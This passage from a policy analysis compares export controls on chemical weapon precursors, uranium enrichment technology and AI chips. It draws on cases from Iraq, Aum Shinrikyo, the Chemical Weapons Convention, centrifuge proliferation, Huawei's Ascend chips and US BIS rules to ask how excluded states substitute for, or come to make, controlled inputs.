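Each step an excluded state takes back toward raw materials makes it more independent. It also makes controls harder to design, because the chemicals are more common and have more legitimate buyers. The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) notes that Iraq has oil, gas, sulfur and phosphate rock, and that by-products of processing them can be used to make some precursors. UN monitors therefore had to watch part of the country's mining and petrochemical industries as well as its chemical plants. They could do so only because the Security Council had imposed extraordinary terms on Iraq after its defeat in 1991. Export-licensing groups have no such powers over a country's mines.

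Whether a state can replace imported precursors depends on the weapon. The Iraq Survey Group found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed producing chemical munitions after 1991, but judged that in 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard within three to six months. A former Iraqi specialist thought Iraq could have produced nerve agents within two years, provided that it could import the phosphorus compounds it needed. These estimates suggest that Iraq had little need of foreign suppliers for mustard but still depended on them for nerve agents.

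Governments could also punish the suppliers, although they did so late. Alcolac, an American producer of the mustard precursor thiodiglycol, pleaded guilty in 1989 to an export offense involving the chemical. In 2005, 17 years after the Iran-Iraq war ended, a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors also needed evidence that some governments did not want to share. UNMOVIC reports that it could not clear up several important purchases because former suppliers and their governments would not disclose how they had helped Iraq.

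### Aum Shinrikyo: supply or skill

Unlike Iraq, which had to import its chemicals, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo could buy them at home. Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and sending thousands to hospitals. It bought chemicals and equipment through companies it owned in Japan, one of the world's largest chemical markets. Japan belonged to the Australia Group, but the group's members license exports, so its controls did not cover these domestic purchases.

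The fullest account of the program is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed members of the cult, including prisoners on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). They found that the chemical program was far more successful than the biological one, which failed. A cult chemist with graduate training made sarin in the laboratory. The cult then built a plant to produce tons of it, but the plant leaked and never worked as planned. The cult also had difficulty spreading the agent effectively.

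These difficulties suggest that Aum lacked skill more than supplies. Contrasting the two programs at the study's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The condition about training matters. In late 2003, a small network in Baghdad recruited a chemist with no background in chemical weapons. It easily acquired chemicals and equipment from farmers and local shops but failed to produce the agents it wanted. The Iraq Survey Group investigated but could not tell whether the network had lacked the right precursors or the right expertise.

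Aum never faced a domestic control on precursors, so its history cannot show that one would have been useless. A shortage of skill is the main limit only when supplies are plentiful. If Japanese sellers had needed a license for the precursors closest to sarin, Aum would have had to make them from more ordinary chemicals, adding steps to a program already struggling with production. A control might also have exposed the program, because a plant meant to produce tons of agent needs large orders, and such orders from unfamiliar companies could have attracted attention.

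But Aum used a far smaller amount on the subway. The cult destroyed most of its stock early in 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound. Two months later, its chemists made the subway batch from material they had kept back. A limit on large purchases would have been a much greater obstacle to Aum's plans for mass production than to the subway attack.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's answer to substitution

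The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, deals with substitution partly by sorting known chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to the danger they pose and their industrial use.

| Schedule | Contents | Example | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents and the precursors closest to them, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | At most one metric ton in total per member state, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
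| 2 | Precursors and toxic chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol | Declarations and inspections above set quantities; no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Precursors and toxic chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics | Declarations above 30 metric tons a year; assurances about end use for exports to non-members |

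The schedules cover precursors as well as the agents themselves, but the controls loosen with each step back from the agent. The drafters had little choice, because the Schedule 1 rules would paralyze the plastics industry if they applied to phosgene, and under Article XI of the convention, controls must not hamper peaceful trade in chemicals. A state that switches to earlier-stage chemicals therefore faces less checking by officials.

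The second answer is the general purpose criterion in Article II. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A weapon maker therefore cannot escape the ban by switching to an unlisted chemical. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on any schedule, but the criterion already made the weapon illegal. Members added agents of that family to Schedule 1 the following year.

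Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons of chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules because it is needed to disinfect water. The criterion made the attacks violations of the convention, but it did not make chlorine harder to get. Customs officers can check a shipment against a list, but judging a buyer's intent takes inspectors or intelligence.

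American chip rules combine similar elements. The main control works like a schedule, listing chips by measured performance. The rules of October 2022 also require licenses for many less powerful chips if the exporter knows they will go into a large supercomputer in China. This second control is meant to prevent substitution, since a developer without leading chips might use many ordinary ones instead, but it depends on exporters knowing where their chips will end up.

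### Older chips in larger numbers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to fissile material and chemical precursors. They argue that the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and performance on standard benchmarks. This correlation is evidence that capable models are hard to build without large amounts of compute, although better algorithms reduce the amount needed. It is not evidence that the compute must come from leading chips, because an arithmetic operation on an old chip contributes as much to training as the same operation on a new one. Whether older chips can replace leading ones therefore depends on the cost of getting the operations from them.

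The table gives rough estimates, based on NVIDIA's published specifications, of how many chips of each generation would match the peak speed of 10,000 B200s in 16-bit arithmetic, and how much power the chips alone would draw.

| Chip and year of announcement | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Maximum power per chip | Chips needed | Total chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | 125 | 300 W | 180,000 | 54 MW |
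| A100, 2020 | 312 | 400 W | 72,000 | 29 MW |
| H100, 2022 | 989 | 700 W | 23,000 | 16 MW |
| B200, 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 W | 10,000 | 10 MW |

Using A100s would thus take about seven times as many chips and three times as much power. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 19 megawatts would cost about $13 million a year, which is little compared with the several hundred million dollars it costs to buy 10,000 B200s. Finding 72,000 A100s, and the buildings and network equipment to run them, would be a larger problem. If a developer could get only 10,000 A100s, a training run that takes three months on 10,000 B200s would take nearly 22 months, and competitors would have trained something better by then.

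The table understates the advantage of newer chips. They can also compute in 8-bit arithmetic at about twice the speed, which the A100 does not support in the form developers use for training. Larger clusters also break down more often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 72,000 would stop about every 40 minutes. Engineers can save progress frequently and restart, but the lost time adds up, as does the time chips spend waiting for data from one another.

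Other chips vary widely as substitutes for NVIDIA's AI chips. Bitcoin-mining chips are useless for AI because they can compute only one function. Gaming cards do the right arithmetic, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on its H100 AI chip, and lacks the fast direct links between chips that large training runs rely on. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, are a full substitute, and Google trains its Gemini models on them. But TPUs need the same advanced fabrication and high-bandwidth memory as NVIDIA's chips, and American controls define chips by performance, so an excluded buyer cannot avoid the controls by switching brands.

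### What Chinese developers trained on

DeepSeek's V3 model, the best-known Chinese result, is limited evidence of substitution because it was trained on chips of the same generation as NVIDIA's H100. According to DeepSeek's technical report from December 2024, training took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the final run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic but slower links between chips, which DeepSeek's engineers worked around with great skill. DeepSeek also used 512 H800s for the reasoning training of its R1 model, according to its 2025 paper in *Nature*.

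Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, tested substitution more directly. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model with 290 billion parameters on a mix of hardware that included lower-grade chips. The paper estimates that processing a trillion tokens, the fragments of text on which models train, would cost 6.35 million yuan on high-performance chips and 5.08 million on lower-grade ones. The lower-grade chips were 20% cheaper to use because high-performance chips were so expensive for a Chinese buyer. Controls had probably helped to raise that price, so D can be low compared with what an excluded buyer would pay for controlled chips and still be well above what an American developer pays. Some training runs also became unstable, and much of the saving depended on the company's engineering.

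Huawei has reported the largest runs on Chinese-designed chips. It trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its Ascend chips, according to its April 2025 technical report. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 10^25 FLOP. That is more than DeepSeek used for V3, but far below that year's frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, nearly fifty times as much. Huawei sells Ascend chips, so it had a commercial interest in presenting the run as a success.

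Other developers have had more trouble. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the work, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. The reported causes were unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and immature software. In January 2026 Zhipu, another Chinese developer, announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. This is evidence that Chinese developers can complete training on Ascends, but it is only weak evidence about frontier runs because the model has about 16 billion parameters.

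Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 gives an idea of how much extra money and power it takes to replace controlled chips. It links 384 Ascend 910C chips to compete with an NVIDIA system of 72 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it was about 1.7 times as fast as the NVIDIA system at peak but drew almost four times the power, so it used 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Press reports put its price at about $8 million, compared with roughly $3 million for NVIDIA's, or about 60% more per unit of peak speed. The gap would be wider in real training if developers lost more time to faults and software problems on Huawei's system.

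A penalty of this size would stop few determined states. Iraq paid inflated prices for precursors in the middle of a war, and China has far more money and enough electricity to cover the waste. The penalty matters more in a close race, because a developer that gets half as much computing from the same budget falls behind unless it spends more or has better algorithms. Even the cheap route may be too expensive for the terrorists and smugglers whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to exclude.

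These comparisons also assume that the substitute is available in quantity. TSMC had made many of the processor dies in Huawei's Ascend chips, for another customer, and Huawei relied on a stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory. These chips replaced NVIDIA's but still depended on foreign factories. The closest counterpart to Iraq's phosphorus compounds is therefore the fabrication and memory that every competitive AI chip requires, rather than any one model of chip. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use its own high-bandwidth memory.

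## Who can make the input: uranium, centrifuges and chip manufacturing

A buyer who needs a controlled input but cannot obtain it may still learn to make it. Iraq was trying to do this when it planned its own precursor plants, and Huawei is trying to make its own high-bandwidth memory. How long this takes depends largely on why the input had so few suppliers.

Supply is concentrated when a handful of producers account for nearly all of it, but several different causes can keep the number that small.

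| Cause of concentration | What keeps outsiders out | How they get in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geology | Few known deposits | Prospecting, or mining poorer ore at higher cost | Uranium in 1944 |
| Capital | A plant costs more than most buyers can raise | State funding | Gaseous diffusion plants |
| Secrecy | Nobody has published the method | Espionage, emigration or publication | Centrifuges before 1960 |
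| Accumulated skill | Engineers learn the process only by running it for years | Time, and hiring people who have done it | Leading chip plants |

A chokepoint often has more than one of these causes. An outsider has to overcome all of them, so the one that takes longest to overcome determines how long the chokepoint lasts.

### The attempt to buy up the ore

The first nuclear supply control relied on the small number of places where high-grade uranium ore was known to exist. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium and thorium around the world. The richest known uranium mine was in the Belgian Congo, and the trust secured its output along with most of the other high-grade ore then known. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it lacked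 good ore.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Its forces had found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and its mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia supplied more. Much of this ore was poor, but a government that wants a bomb will pay far more for uranium than a commercial buyer would. High prices also led prospectors to search elsewhere, and within about ten years they had found large deposits in Canada, Australia and the American West. Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and the trust had bought only the small part that was cheapest to mine.

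### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

Control then depended on the next step. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) called producing the nuclear material the first and most difficult of three stages in making a weapon. In the 1940s and 1950s, the main way to enrich uranium was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster, by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of the molecular weights:

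√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

Each stage can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Turning natural uranium into 90% uranium-235 means raising that ratio about 1,260 times, which takes at least ln(1,260)/ln(1.0043), or about 1,660 stages. Working plants needed more stages, each with its own pumps and barriers, and the electricity bill was enormous. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, who compares the consumption to nearly three times that of Detroit. Money was not the only obstacle. France had enough, but trouble with barriers and compressor seals helped push the expected start of the highly enriched uranium section of its plant from 1963 to 1967.

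A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move toward the wall. One fairly simple machine raises the ratio by about 30%, so the minimum under the same formula falls to about 27 stages, though each stage consists of many machines side by side. The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges and dropped them because they kept breaking down.

The National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012) describes how this barrier fell. After the war, captive German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union helped develop a short, simple centrifuge that ran reliably. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went home, briefed American officials in 1957 and rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. The US Atomic Energy Commission then paid the contractor Union Carbide to find out how easily others could do the same. In 15 months,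 a team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and ran a group of connected centrifuges at 80% efficiency.

A Union Carbide study of February 1960 estimated that a small secret centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a diffusion plant. The study estimated that a first weapon would take about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for Israel or Brazil, and eight for Cuba or Egypt, which would also need help from a more advanced country. The US Atomic Energy Commission believed that 20 to 30 countries besides West Germany and the United States had the necessary skills. It wanted the Germans and the Dutch to classify their centrifuge research, but Zippe's report on the Virginia work was already in circulation.

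### Kemp's study of centrifuge programs

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined whether export controls could still keep centrifuges out of reach. He drew on the histories of 21 programs and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News' *3 Questions*). He concluded that technology stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, because the basic centrifuge had stayed the same while ordinary machine tools and engineering skills had spread. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal resources.

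The teams were small. Australia's program began with two people and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Brazil's had ten to twenty in its early years and first enriched uranium in 1982, about three years after it began. Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

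The commercial enrichment business is still hard to enter. Four companies, in Russia, Western Europe and China, supply nearly all the world's commercial enrichment. A large power reactor uses more than 100,000 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, and a commercial plant has to supply many reactors at a competitive price. Enriching the uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 SWU, and the bomb's maker can tolerate waste and breakdowns. The commercial market can therefore remain concentrated long after enrichment has stopped being a chokepoint for weapons.

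Kemp wants governments to do more to change the reasons states want weapons. He would keep the controls because they limit access to high-performance centrifuges and hinder other routes to a bomb. They can also make things harder for states that manage research badly, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as examples.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly agrees in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. By his count, 13 of 20 countries built enrichment plants without outside help, and he credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with most of the restraint since 1970. Only nine members are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and all but two, Iraq and Syria, gave it up or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. He also notes, as Kemp concedes, that controls force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time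 solving problems that a supplier would have solved.

The choice of cases weakens Kemp's argument. Many of the self-reliant programs belonged to countries such as Sweden and Italy, which had strong industries and never built a bomb. Pakistan, Iran and Libya, which caused much more alarm, relied on foreign designs and parts, some of them from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Importing may simply have been quicker, but their reliance on it suggests that these governments did not find the basic machine easy to develop. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 and did not enrich uranium in a full cascade until 2006, although it suspended the work for part of that time under diplomatic pressure. Kemp's evidence is strong against the claim that controls can deny centrifuges to a competent state, but much weaker against the claim that they delay a less competent one.

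Laser enrichment could remove another barrier or prove too difficult to matter. The company that abandoned the American laser program also dropped the Australian Silex process in 2003 because it was too expensive. Acton asks whether a profitable laser plant would encourage other states to develop their own, even if its owners kept the details secret. Knowing that a method works can save others years of doubt, as Zippe's demonstration did for the Americans. Silex's current developer has applied for a license to build a commercial plant in Kentucky, so we may soon find out.

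### Agreements among nuclear suppliers

Concentrated supply helps a control only if the suppliers refuse the same buyers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows exports of specialized nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under international inspection, but it does not list the equipment. Exporting states began meeting in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss official Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. This group, known as the Zangger Committee, published the list in 1974. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and stayed out of the committee.

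India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its guidelines, published in 1978, members were to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to buyers who accepted inspection. After inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its nuclear program, the group added controls on dual-use goods in 1992.

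*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) examines why the suppliers held back. Suppliers compete for market share, so a buyer can play them off against one another to get lower prices and looser conditions. Only great powers can force suppliers into a cartel, and only if the rivalry between those powers is mild enough. Her theory therefore predicts rapid proliferation early in the Cold War, slower proliferation once the superpowers began to cooperate, and almost none while the United States was the only great power.

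To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants.

| Period | Relations among great powers | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Intense rivalry between two powers | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Milder rivalry between two powers | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One great power | 1 (and South Africa disarmed) |

Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975. The pattern fits her theory, but three periods are too few to separate the cartel's effect from other explanations for the small number of nuclear-armed states. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) explains sensitive nuclear exports by the supplier's strategic position, which would make commercial competition less important. Gheorghe's data cover sales of whole facilities but not of components, and Pakistan bought its centrifuge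 plant largely in pieces.

A cartel can stop sales of a technology, but it loses much of its power once outsiders can make the technology themselves. The publisher's summary of Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, names Brazil among the latecomers that met a "coordinated wall of supplier discipline", but Brazil enriched uranium anyway, with its own centrifuges.

### Lithography, foundries and memory

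Skill is a larger barrier in chip manufacturing than it was in uranium enrichment. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light that air and glass absorb. The machines therefore work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with the technology did not appear until 2019. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that had once led the lithography business, gave up on EUV. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China.

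Making leading chips takes production experience as well as the right machines. Intel could buy EUV machines and spent tens of billions of dollars on its plants, yet it fell behind TSMC and came to rely on TSMC to make some of its best products. Manufacturing a chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by finding and removing small faults over many months of production. TSMC has more customers and more production to learn from than any rival, which makes it hard to catch up with.

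Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so its production is somewhat less exclusive, but even they find it hard to make. Each unit is a stack of thin memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. Samsung, long the world's largest memory maker, did not get its 12-layer version of one generation past NVIDIA's tests until 2025.

The governments that host these firms have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for chips and coordinate by negotiation and under American pressure. In October 2023 the United States introduced new controls on chipmaking tools, apparently to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had recently adopted (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and claimed authority over certain foreign-made tools that contain any American-origin chip. It also told exporters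 to presume that all such tools contain one. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, this brings virtually every chipmaking tool in the world within reach of the rules.

On Gheorghe's theory, this arrangement should be strong for now, because all the leading suppliers are in countries that depend on the United States for security. But it excludes China, the other great power, whereas the Soviet Union helped run the nuclear cartel. If China becomes able to export good AI chips, third countries will be able to bargain with each side by threatening to buy from the other.

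### What China can make

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. It generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced working chips. The government's target for those was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China is closer to replacing imported deep-ultraviolet machines, which use older technology. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC, China's leading foundry, was testing one made by a Shanghai company.

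SMIC already makes fairly advanced chips with deep-ultraviolet machines from ASML. The wavelength of the machines' light is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC exposes a single layer several times, which adds steps and chances for error. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. Huawei was aiming for 60%, which would give it about 50% more working chips from each wafer.

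Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis put the year's output at about 800,000, largely because it counted chips assembled from processor dies that TSMC had made before the United States intervened. Much of Huawei's output may therefore have been Chinese only in its final assembly. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026.

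Memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary computer memory, could make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for 250,000 Huawei 910Cs, which use eight each. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of computing power was about 5% of NVIDIA's and would fall to 2% by 2027, because NVIDIA was growing faster. McGuire supports strict controls, and his figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers, but even if China's output were three times his estimate for Huawei, it would still be far below NVIDIA's.

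Centrifuges are therefore a less discouraging precedent for chip controls than Kemp's conclusion might suggest. A small, inefficient enrichment plant can make enough uranium for a bomb, but a chip plant of that kind cannot supply a frontier developer, which needs many thousands of good chips and better ones a few years later.

### Chinese designs and foreign foundries

A Chinese company that cannot buy NVIDIA's chips can also design its own and have a foreign foundry make them, as Huawei did with TSMC. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that BIS was concerned about designers who misstated their chips' performance and purpose, so foundries could not tell whether export controls applied.

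BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this is to work with a designer that BIS has individually approved, or with an "authorized" designer, which only has to meet set criteria. From April 2026, authorized status was to expire 180 days after a designer applied for approval (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*).

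The November 2026 rule leaves foundries fewer ways to rebut the presumption. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports that it applies to logic chips made on the "16/14 nanometer" process or a finer one, if they also meet transistor-count criteria. Designers based in China and many other countries, or owned by companies based there, can no longer overcome the presumption unless they are approved or authorized. A foundry also needs a US license to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if their designer has neither status. Holland & Knight points out that companies from some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

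The rule covers a process that is about ten years old and that manufacturers use for phones, televisions and cars. TSMC paused shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked whether they complied, according to a third-hand report that the company has not confirmed. The rule may cut off a supply of good dies that Huawei could not have made in China. It also gives Chinese designers a strong reason to move their orders to SMIC.

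### Whether denial speeds up indigenous production

Critics of the controls often argue that refusing to sell chips to China only makes it build its own industry sooner. This counts against the controls only if four things are true: China would otherwise have remained a customer, the controls send money and orders to Chinese producers, those producers are held back by a lack of money and orders, and they succeed early enough to outweigh what the controls achieved in the meantime.

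China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced ambitious targets for domestic production in 2015. But the controls probably contributed to the increase in funding in 2024, when the fund's third phase raised 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), about as much as the first two together.

The controls' effect on orders is easier to see. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and he called the controls a failure. He had a commercial interest in ending them, but the lost sales gave Huawei customers that it would have struggled to attract with the quality of its chips. Resuming sales might not reverse this, because by September 2025 Beijing was willing to protect its own producers whether or not American companies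 would sell. That month, according to the *Financial Times*, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that NVIDIA had made for them.

A lack of orders holds back Chinese producers of some products more than others. Chinese makers of simpler tools benefit when a foundry can no longer buy the foreign version, because working with the foundry gives them a plant in which to test and improve their machines. EUV lithography and advanced memory depend much more on skill, and the experience of Nikon, Canon and Intel suggests that companies do not acquire it quickly even when they have customers and money. Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, while controls on tools make those chips harder to produce. Delay in restricting the tools weakened the tool controls by giving Chinese customers time to stock up, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine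 sales in the first quarter of 2024.

Supporters of the controls reply that the purpose is delay. Suppose China would become self-sufficient in year E under the controls and in a later year F under free trade. The controls restrict its supply of chips until E. Between E and F, China no longer needs foreign chips but would still have been buying them under free trade, so the supplier loses those sales and the option of cutting China off when it would hurt China more. But the United States benefits from that option only if it would eventually use it.

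The answer therefore depends on when the danger comes. A government that expects the most dangerous years to fall before E can accept faster Chinese progress as a worthwhile trade-off, but one that needs the controls to hold for decades cannot. Nobody can estimate E with much confidence, and Groves's error shows how unreliable long forecasts can be. If Reuters's sources are right, China will not have working chips from its own EUV machines before about 2030, and large-scale production would take longer. A simpler way to print fine circuits could bring that date forward, just as Zippe's centrifuge let countries enrich uranium without copying a diffusion plant.

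## Inputs that are used up and inputs that last

Until an excluded country can make a controlled input itself, the supplier's leverage depends on how soon that country has to buy more. Some inputs are flows, which buyers use up and must regularly replace. Others are stocks, which keep working for years after delivery. Cutting off a flow hurts the buyer as soon as its reserves run out, while cutting off a stock only stops the buyer from adding to what it has.

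Reactors use up their fuel, and most power reactors need part of it replaced every one to two years. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so suppliers mostly refused to sell it uranium. By 2008 its own mines could not produce enough, and its reactors were running at about half capacity. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules, and imports resumed. The shortage had reduced India's electricity generation but had not stopped it from having nuclear weapons, which need far less uranium than its power stations.

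Laboratory reagents are a flow too. So is ordered DNA, although a laboratory can copy sequences it already has and only needs to order new ones. A benchtop synthesizer replaces those orders with a machine that lasts for years, though its owner must still buy reagents. Centrifuges last even longer, and some belonging to the European enrichment company Urenco have run for more than 25 years. AI chips are also a stock. They need electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts, but no further deliveries from NVIDIA.

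Cutting off reactor fuel or chips does not take away the separated plutonium or trained model weights that a state or company already has. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a file of weights does not decay. But tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a bomb's yield, decays by about 5.5% a year, so arsenals that use it need a continuing supply.

### North Korea's plutonium

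North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Its small reactor at Yongbyon ran on natural uranium from its own mines, so the country needed neither enrichment nor imported fuel. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Under an agreement that October, it shut down the reactor and left the rods in storage under IAEA supervision, and the United States promised it two power reactors and half a million tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

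The United States and its partners could stop the oil deliveries, and they did so in November 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors the next month and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. A year later Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon and found the storage pool empty. North Korean officials told him they had reprocessed all the rods. The plutonium came to roughly 25 to 30 kilograms, at least three times the eight kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

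Stopping the oil hurt North Korea, but the rods had been in the country all along, and only inspectors and a political bargain had kept them out of the reprocessing plant. The case is strong evidence that a supplier loses most of its leverage over a weapons program once the material for the weapons is inside the country, but weak evidence about states that depend on imports, because North Korea had made its own reactor fuel.

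A government that expects to lose access to nuclear material can try to remove it first. In 1994, with Kazakhstan's consent, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of the country. The same approach would not work for model weights, because nobody can be sure that every copy is gone.

### How fast a fixed stock of chips loses its share

Cutting off a buyer's supply of chips works mainly because computing power keeps growing elsewhere. Suppose the world's installed computing power multiplies by g each year and nobody retires any chips. The stock was 1/g of its present size a year ago, so 1 − 1/g of it is less than a year old. A buyer who cannot add chips keeps its existing ones, but its share of the world's stock falls to 1/gⁿ of its original level after n years. If g is 2.5, 60% of the stock is less than a year old, and the buyer's share falls to 16% of its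 original level in two years.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million NVIDIA H100s. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The stock had roughly tripled during the year, and Epoch expected similar growth in 2026. A November 2026 entry in Epoch's *Data Insights* estimates 2.6-fold growth over the latest year.

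According to Epoch AI, its other recent figure, 2.5-fold a year since 2024, measures growth in the capacity added each quarter, not in the stock. But if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, because the older chips become a negligible part of it.

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Capacity less than a year old | Former share left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
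|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Hypothetical slowdown | 33% | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5-fold | Quarterly additions since 2024 | 60% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.6-fold | Capacity, latest year | 62% | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3-fold | Stock in 2025 | 67% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 78% | 22% | 5% | 1% |

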